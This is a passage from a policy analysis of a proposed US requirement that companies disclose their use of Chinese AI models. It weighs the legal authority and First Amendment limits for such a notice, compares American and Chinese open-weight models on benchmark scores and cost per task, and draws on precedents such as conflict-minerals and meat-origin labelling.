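Industry objected, and in June GSA dropped the ban. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the replacement, a duty to "maximize" the use of models from companies incorporated in the United States. Chinese models would still have had trouble qualifying because, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the core model could not come from a developer subject to the "direction, influence or control" of an adversary government. Running a Chinese model such as Qwen on US servers would not have avoided this restriction. Letson et al. expected contractors to find the test technically and legally complex. Contractors would also have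 had to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model.

GSA settled the wording in late September, and the clause took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor only uses AI internally, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). So the clause could cover an agency's purchase of Cursor, but not a caterer's use of Kimi to plan deliveries to that agency.

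The final clause exempts the main contractor from imposing the conditions on foreign control on its suppliers for "fully open" models, but not for open-weight models. The exception requires published training data and code, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so Qwen and Kimi would probably not qualify. Will reports that Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had written to GSA urging that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Airbnb has used essentially the same argument to defend its own use of Qwen.

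Contractors report to the official in charge of the contract, not to the public, and must report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours. GSA could perhaps require a public statement about the product it is buying, but requiring one about the rest of a contractor's business would be legally risky. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled their speech outside the funded programme.

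Courts can give the government wide latitude when it refuses to buy a product. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain on a broad reading of a 2018 law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Homeland Security used the same law against DeepSeek. The government is therefore on firmer legal ground barring Qwen from every federal agency than requiring Airbnb to disclose on a website that it uses Qwen.

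### A new law

Congress could remove most of the doubt about authority by passing a law that requires disclosure, which none of the bills already introduced would do. The law could specify which companies must disclose, define a Chinese model, name an agency to enforce the duty and set a penalty. It could also require suppliers to tell their customers about base models, which securities law would require only of listed suppliers.

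Passing a statute would take much longer than making a Treasury announcement, and its supporters would need votes from members of Congress whose districts include companies that use these models. The statute would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits Congress as much as it limits the Treasury.

### What a formal rulemaking would involve

An agency's proposed rule would have to name the law it relied on, which would be the first public test of whether officials had a legal basis for the November plan. Companies would then have time to comment, often 30 to 60 days. The agency must answer significant objections, explain its final choice and usually wait at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect. The White House budget office reviews important rules at both the proposed and final stages. Completing the whole process in a year would be fairly quick.

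A second law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, applies when an agency requires ten or more people or companies to provide information, whether to the agency or to the public. The agency must take comments on the burden and get the budget office's approval. Without a valid approval number, it generally cannot punish anyone for failing to comply. Officials therefore could not easily make the plan binding by sending the same letter to 50 companies.

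To move faster, agencies can skip the comment period for matters of foreign affairs or when they have good cause, as the Treasury often does for sanctions rules. Courts may be less willing to accept this if the rule dictates what American companies write on their own websites. Trump's 2025 deregulation order also requires agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for each new one, though it exempts national security and foreign affairs.

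In June, GSA (2026) asked for comments on a draft of the contract clause and left open whether it would change its purchasing rules quickly, write a formal regulation, or do both. It received more than 75 comments, changed the draft considerably, and issued the result as a "class deviation", which effectively serves as agency policy until GSA replaces or withdraws it. The formal rulemaking is still to come. GSA could act before that rulemaking because it was setting the terms of its own contracts. The Treasury would not have that option if it required disclosure from Airbnb.

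### Compelled speech in four cases

The First Amendment protects a company's freedom not to speak as well as its freedom to speak, although it protects advertising and labelling less than political opinion. The government can clearly require ingredient lists, but there is dispute over what else it can make companies disclose.

A lenient test for required commercial disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a government may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or too burdensome. Where this test doesn't apply,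 the government must generally show at least that the requirement directly serves a substantial interest and does not burden speech more than necessary.

Airbnb's silence about Qwen does not deceive anyone in the way the Ohio advertisement did, so the plan would need a broader reading of *Zauderer*. The D.C. Circuit adopted one in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), when it upheld labels stating where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The full court held that interests other than preventing deception can justify a factual disclosure. It cited the long history of origin labels, consumers' interest in buying American meat, and the usefulness of knowing the meat's source during a disease outbreak.

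A year later, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a three-judge panel of the same court ruled against part of the conflict-minerals rule, confirming its 2014 decision. The rule, made under the 2010 law, applied to companies whose products contained tin, gold and certain other minerals that might have financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If a company could not rule that out, it had to state that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". Two of the three judges thought this made companies confess moral responsibility for a war. They also held that *Zauderer* applies only to advertising and to labels at the point of sale. The ruling left the duties to investigate and report in place.

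The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned California centres that discourage abortion. The state required licensed centres to post a notice about its free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court ruled five to four that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centres to state, in as many as 13 languages, that they were unlicensed. That statement was true and about the centres themselves, but the Court rejected the requirement as too burdensome, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm. The majority said it was not questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

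### Two notices in court

Suppose a rule required Airbnb to post one of the two notices below. Both are illustrations, and nobody in government has proposed either.

Airbnb uses Qwen, an AI model developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. US providers run the model on servers in the United States.

> Warning: Airbnb uses Chinese AI. Chinese AI may give the Chinese Communist Party access to your data and endangers national security.

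The factual notice would have a good chance of being upheld. It is short, accurate and about Airbnb's own service, much like a label on beef. Airbnb sells bookings through its website, so a notice on the booking page would probably count as disclosure at the point of sale even under the narrow view in the minerals case. A notice about DoorDash's internal use of Kimi would be more doubtful, because DoorDash does not sell that system.

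Airbnb's best reply would be that Chinese AI is a controversial topic. After *NIFLA*, lawyers disagree about whether "uncontroversial" describes the statement or its subject. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held in 2019 that a factual statement is not controversial just because it relates to a heated debate. Airbnb and DoorDash are based in San Francisco, but they could probably sue the agency in Washington, where the minerals decision is binding.

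Airbnb could also challenge the evidence for the rule. A long history and surveys of shoppers supported origin labels for meat. Officials would need something comparable for AI, such as proof that customers want to know or test results showing a risk that remains when the models run on American servers. CAISI's findings on political slant and hijacking would help, but they vary so much between models that a judge might ask why the notice depends on a model's country of origin. A rule that covered Airbnb but exempted the government's own websites would look weaker still, because the judge could suspect officials did not take the risk very seriously.

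The warning would very probably fail in court. Its first sentence is factual, but the claim about data would be misleading for a model that sends nothing to China. The claim about national security is a disputed opinion. In 2023 the same western appeals court blocked California from requiring a cancer warning on the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientific bodies disagreed about the danger. Officials could improve the warning by limiting it to companies that use a Chinese developer's own API and describing what happens to the data. For DeepSeek's service, a sentence such as "your messages go to servers in China" could be lawful even if it alarmed users.

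Thomson Reuters could raise a special objection even to the factual notice. If a rule made it describe its retrained model simply as "Chinese AI", it could argue that the label was inaccurate. Any version of the rule would be easier to defend if companies could add their own explanation.

### Whether an aim of shaming would hurt the rule

The phrase "name and shame" was Reuters', so companies could not prove much with it. They would have far better evidence if an official used it in a speech or an email.

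Wanting to change people's behaviour is not unlawful in itself. Health warnings on cigarettes, for example, are meant to discourage smoking. The judges in the minerals case objected more narrowly to the government making companies condemn themselves. If officials announced that the notice was meant to disgrace companies, Airbnb could argue that even a neutral sentence amounted to an admission of wrongdoing. Officials would also find it harder to defend the notice as information for customers.

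Hiding the aim could be worse. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official reason appeared contrived. If officials defended the notice as consumer information but had written in emails about embarrassing Airbnb, a court could reject the rule because of the mismatch, without deciding the First Amendment question.

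In the meat case, Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, thought the real purpose of the labels was to support American farmers against foreign competition, and that this was a good enough reason to require them. He believed the government had avoided admitting this for fear of offending other countries. Kavanaugh is now on the Supreme Court. The government might win at least his vote by saying openly that the notice is meant to reduce dependence on Chinese AI, but that would annoy the Chinese government, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

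The requirement could survive a legal challenge even if the government had mixed motives. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale or closure, which Congress had passed out of concern about both data collection and Chinese manipulation of what users saw. The Court found that Congress would have acted on the data risk alone. To make a similar argument, officials would need a record showing that they would have required the notice for security reasons even if it embarrassed nobody.

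The government could avoid much of the constitutional problem by publishing the information itself instead of making companies do so. In the minerals case, the judges suggested that the SEC could collect reports and publish its own list of products. The Treasury or the FTC might do the same for Chinese models. But federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets that companies have given them, unless another law allows it. Airbnb could hardly call its use of Qwen a secret after its chief executive had talked about it. A company whose use of a Chinese model was still unknown, as Anysphere's was before anyone identified Kimi inside Composer 2, would have a much better claim.

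## Whether publication would change what companies use

The November plan is based on the assumption that companies would rather drop a Chinese model than admit to using one. Reuters did not report an estimate of how many would do so. The cost of switching probably matters more than embarrassment. A company might replace a model for a few thousand dollars just to avoid disclosing it, but it would have good reason to put up with some criticism if switching cost millions.

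### Who would apply the pressure

Ordinary customers would probably apply the least pressure, because few would see the notice. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. More guests would see a line on Airbnb's booking page, but it would put pressure on Airbnb only if they cared enough to book somewhere else, and a rival site might use Qwen too.

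Business customers are more likely than individual users to act on the notice. A bank's security staff review suppliers' documents as part of their job, and losing one bank would hurt a small software company more than losing a thousand hobbyists. Investors would care mainly if the notice threatened sales, and some might be pleased that the company had found a cheap model.

Government buyers already have rules about the AI they purchase, but the federal contract clause mostly doesn't cover the AI a supplier uses elsewhere in its business. A public notice would show a contracting officer which Chinese models the supplier uses there. To avoid questions about them, a supplier might stop using Qwen entirely, even if nobody could lawfully require it to.

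Congress can put more immediate pressure on companies. On 31 July the House chairmen gave DoorDash two weeks to list every Chinese model it used and all the safety tests it had run on them, and another week to bring the responsible staff to a briefing, according to 凤凰网. Public notices would give the chairmen a list of companies to write to next. A famous company might well decide that a cheap model was not worth the legal work of answering such a letter, though a 12-person startup could reasonably expect never to receive one.

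### What companies have done so far

Anysphere's case is the closest to a test of whether publication changes what companies use, because outsiders exposed its use of Kimi K2.5 in March 2026. In May, less than three weeks after the chairmen wrote to it, Anysphere released Composer 2.5 on the same Chinese base model. No public figures appear to show whether customers left Cursor over Kimi. If many had left, Anysphere would have had a strong reason to change the base model, but it may have been too far into training the new version to switch.

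DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang announced in July that Kimi K2.6 combined with Anthropic's Fable 5 had beaten a pair of Anthropic models in internal tests and cost less (杨, 2026, *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查*). He evidently expected this to impress other engineers. A notice saying that DoorDash uses Kimi would repeat what the company had already publicized.

Airbnb also kept its Qwen models, though by November it was stressing how much of its AI was American. The National Archives, a government agency, is the only user known to have dropped a Chinese model straight after publicity.

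These cases suggest that companies can often tolerate being named, but the sample is biased. The companies in the news are those that liked Chinese models enough to talk about them or build a product on them. A company that read about the inquiry and quietly dropped Qwen would not appear among these cases.

No published survey appears to have asked business buyers whether they would leave a supplier over a Chinese base model. An experiment would be more useful than a survey. A travel site could show a disclosure notice to a random half of its visitors for a month and compare bookings, which would cost almost nothing.

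### How the American alternatives compare

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into one "Intelligence Index". It has revised the index several times, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

According to Artificial Analysis, the ten highest-scoring open-weight models in April were all Chinese. The best non-Chinese ones were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The House chairmen cite a more recent ranking in which the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny.

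American companies released several more open-weight models in the meantime. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August, has only 30 billion parameters and can run on a PC with one consumer graphics card. Meta released the far larger Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the version of the index then in use, compared with 45 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3, according to *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026).

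But Muse Spark Open was much cheaper to use, at $0.84 per test task compared with about $2 for each of the Chinese models. Its price per token was almost the same as GLM-5.3's, but it wrote about half as many tokens per task. A company that compared only advertised token prices would miss the difference in cost per task.

Reflection AI, a New York company, is also betting on models that write less. It released the weights of Beam, its first model, a day after Meta's release. According to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026), Beam scored about the same in the company's own tests as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had replaced in August. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line. *Reflection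 AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes companies and governments that are unwilling or unable to use Chinese models, and a model slightly behind the best may still suit them.

Closed American models are well ahead of all of these. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis launched on 27 October. The best open-weight models available to download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 32, below Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not released its weights.

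The best open-weight model, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leader by 12 points on the new version and only 3 on the old one. The new version relies more on private tests, which developers cannot easily train for, so the older tests may have overstated how good open-weight models are. The new tasks may also be harder. Either way, the House chairmen's finding that Chinese models are nearly as good as the best looks too generous, though a company doesn't need the best model to summarise complaints.

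Chinese models are no longer always the cheapest, either. In July, Artificial Analysis found that three closed American models, from OpenAI, Meta and xAI, cost between $0.21 and $0.31 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32. DeepSeek then undercut them all with an updated V4 Flash at about $0.03, according to a chart on Simon Willison's blog. In August, GLM-5.3-Flash reached a higher score for $0.09, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported.

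On 9 November, Meta announced another small model, Muse Ember, which it says matches Haiku's best score at about a third of the cost. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that no model on the index scores higher for less money per task. Meta estimated these costs from its proposed prices. If those prices hold, companies that only send requests to another company's model may soon save money by switching from a Chinese one. Airbnb, however, retrains its models, so it needs weights it can alter.

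### One job at four prices

The company in the earlier example summarises 250,000 support cases a day. If its model reads 1,000 tokens per case and writes 100, it reads 250 million tokens a day and writes 25 million. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written, so the daily bill would be 250 × $0.14 + 25 × $0.27 = $41.75.

The table compares this with three other models. The prices for GLM-5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), those for Muse Glimmer from *Muse Glimmer 30B API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5 from 凤凰网. The prices date from June to early December 2026, and some will have changed.

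| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost per day | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Chinese, open-weight) | $0.14 / $0.27 | $42 | $15,000 |
| Muse Glimmer (American, open-weight) | $0.25 / $1.10 | $90 | $33,000 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | $1.40 / $4.40 | $460 | $168,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (American, closed) | $10 / $50 | $3,750 | $1,369,000 |

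Moving from DeepSeek to Muse Glimmer would more than double the bill, adding about $18,000 a year. That is a small sum for a large company, which might gladly pay it to avoid a public notice. Moving from GLM-5.2 to Muse Glimmer would save money, but the company would still have to check the summaries, because Glimmer is a far smaller model.

The last row shows why companies are so alarmed that they might lose cheap models, though few would use Fable 5 for this job. The example is also a simple task. A coding agent can write tens of thousands of tokens on one task, so a small difference in price per token adds up to a large one, and a weaker model may fail and have to start again.

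### The work of switching

For many companies, the main expense of leaving a Chinese model is engineers' time. According to IANS, DoorDash told House investigators that it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, but replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

DoorDash did not say how many people the replacement would need. If it took three engineers, each costing the company $250,000 a year, six months of work would cost $375,000. That is about 21 times the yearly price difference between DeepSeek and Muse Glimmer in the example above. The salaries are invented, but the difference in token prices would have to be much larger to outweigh the cost of labour.

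DoorDash's estimate also suggests which uses companies would drop if they had to disclose them. They would probably replace the models that are easy to move first, since that is the cheapest way to shorten the list, and keep any model that the rest of a system depends on. But when the House chairmen compare AI with Huawei's radios, their main fear is deeply embedded models. The number of disclosed uses could therefore fall by half while the dependence that worries the chairmen barely changed.

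A notice could influence a company's choice more before the company builds anything. An engineer choosing between Qwen and Muse Glimmer for a new product has no existing model to replace, so the prospect of a notice might easily decide a close choice. Officials would need several years to see that effect, and they could mistake it for the effect of better American models.

### Conflict minerals, beef and mine safety

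The rule on minerals from the Congo region shows how hard it is for companies to disclose what their suppliers do not know. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied a random sample of the first reports, which 1,321 companies filed in 2014. An estimated 67 percent of the companies could not tell whether their minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, and none could tell whether the minerals had financed armed groups. By 2017 just over half could say whether their minerals came from the region, so the rule led companies to ask their suppliers more questions.

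The results in Congo were much worse than the rule's supporters had hoped. Many buyers avoided the region. In *More legislation, more violence?* (2018), Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt compared violence in Congolese territories with different numbers of mines, before and after Congress passed the law in 2010. In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44 percent, looting by 51 percent and violence against civilians by 28 percent. One explanation is that armed groups moved from tin and similar minerals to gold, which is easier to smuggle. The Congolese government also banned mining in the region for about six months from September 2010, so the American law may not have caused all of the increase. In 2024 GAO concluded that the disclosure rule had not reduced the violence.

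Nothing comparable would happen if Airbnb dropped Qwen. But companies might avoid Chinese models just as indiscriminately, giving up a fairly secure one such as GLM-5.2 along with an old DeepSeek model that is easy to hijack. They could even end up with a less secure American replacement.

Origin labels on meat are a closer comparison, because they also told customers which country a product came from. Before the labels became compulsory, Loureiro and Umberger (2003) surveyed shoppers in Colorado, who said they would pay 38 percent more for steak certified as American and 58 percent more for hamburger. Taylor and Tonsor (2013) examined supermarket sales before and after the rule took effect in 2009 and found no measurable change in demand. This difference between what shoppers said and what they bought is a good reason to distrust any survey in which Americans say they would boycott companies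 that use Chinese AI.

The meat labels still reduced imports. Pouliot and Sumner (2014) found that American slaughterhouses used fewer Canadian cattle and paid less for them, relative to American ones, after the rule took effect. To label the meat correctly, they had to keep animals from different countries apart, and buying only American cattle was simpler. Canada and Mexico successfully challenged the rule at the World Trade Organization, and Congress repealed it for beef and pork in 2015.

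Anysphere is in a similar position to those slaughterhouses. If it had to tell thousands of business customers about Kimi and then answer their security questions, it might prefer an American base for its next model even if few customers objected. Requiring suppliers to tell their business customers is therefore more likely to change which models companies use than requiring a sentence on a website that hardly anyone reads.

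The most encouraging evidence comes from mine safety, where showing investors information that was already public was apparently enough to change how companies behaved. Since 2010, listed companies that own American mines have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the safety regulator already published them online. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared these mines with others whose owners did not have to report. Safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by about 13 percent in the mines covered by the rule.

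That result may not carry over to AI, because everyone agrees that mining injuries are bad, while investors disagree about whether using Qwen is. An analyst might criticise Airbnb for paying more for an American model that did the same job. Officials could change investors' views by publishing convincing evidence of harm, but much of the effect would then come from that evidence rather than from the companies' disclosures.

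### Ways the notice could backfire

Having to post a notice embarrasses a company only while few other companies have to post one. Under California's law on warnings about cancer-causing chemicals, businesses have posted so many warnings, in car parks, hotels and coffee shops, that customers have little reason to pay attention to any one of them. If every company that buys software containing a Chinese model had to post a notice, most large companies might soon have one, and Airbnb would have no particular reason to be embarrassed by its own. A rule that covered only a few prominent companies would still embarrass them, but it would tell the public much less.

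Companies could also hide their use by buying from suppliers. Suppose a retailer runs Kimi on its own servers. After the rule takes effect, it switches to a product built on Kimi, from a supplier that keeps the base model secret. The retailer can then truthfully say that it knows of no Chinese model in its systems. The government records one fewer user, and the retailer's security staff know less than before about what the company runs. Requiring suppliers to name the base model would mostly prevent this.

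Disclosure would burden small companies more for their size. If the inventory and customers' questions took one engineer three weeks a year, a startup with five engineers would lose more than 1 percent of its engineering time. A company with 2,000 engineers would lose about 0.03 percent even if the work took ten times as long. Exempting companies below a certain revenue would remove most of this burden, but it would also exempt some small suppliers whose products end up in hospitals and banks.

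Some companies would switch from Chinese models to closed American ones, which would please officials worried about Beijing. But those companies could no longer keep their own copy of the model they use, so its supplier could withdraw it or raise the price. They would depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for continued access, whereas they now depend on Alibaba only for new releases, and they would probably pay more.

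### Better American models instead

The obvious alternative to shaming users of Chinese models is to make American models more attractive. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China already favour doing this through federal computing power and government purchases.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute paper by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, proposes a different bargain that would need little public money. The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The paper argues that American open releases are now voluntary and irregular, so companies cannot plan around them. Once weights are public, competition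 between hosts pushes the price of using a model down towards the cost of the computing.

This addresses the reason companies give for using Chinese models, which a notice does not. A regular schedule would also make switching less risky, because DoorDash could spend six months moving to an American model with some confidence that a successor would follow.

Laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. If those models were published, a Chinese developer could download and copy them without needing fake accounts, and criminals could download them too. The risk evaluations are supposed to catch dangerous models, but strict ones would delay the releases or limit them to weaker models, and companies might then keep using Kimi. The laboratories could also decide that the safe harbour was not a good enough reason to release their models.

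Direct support would have to be large to make a difference. Reflection, an American challenger to Kimi, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $6.3 billion for computing power. SpaceX also owns Anysphere, which sells a product built on Kimi. Reflection already has agreements to supply its models to the Energy and Defense Departments, and the chairmen want more government demand of this kind.

American open-weight models may also catch up without either remedy. Meta and Reflection released theirs in October without the safe harbour. Their licences can still put companies off. Aleinikov notes that anyone who uses Muse Spark Open must display "Built with Muse Spark Open" in the product, so a company that switched to it to avoid a notice about Qwen would still have to display a notice. Muse Glimmer's licence is more permissive.

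The estimate that Chinese models account for 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models rests mainly on a September survey, done before Muse Spark Open and Beam came out. If the share falls sharply in the next survey, officials will have less reason to require a notice. If it barely changes, they will need to find out whether companies are staying with Chinese models because of quality, price or the difficulty of switching, since a notice would do little about any of these.
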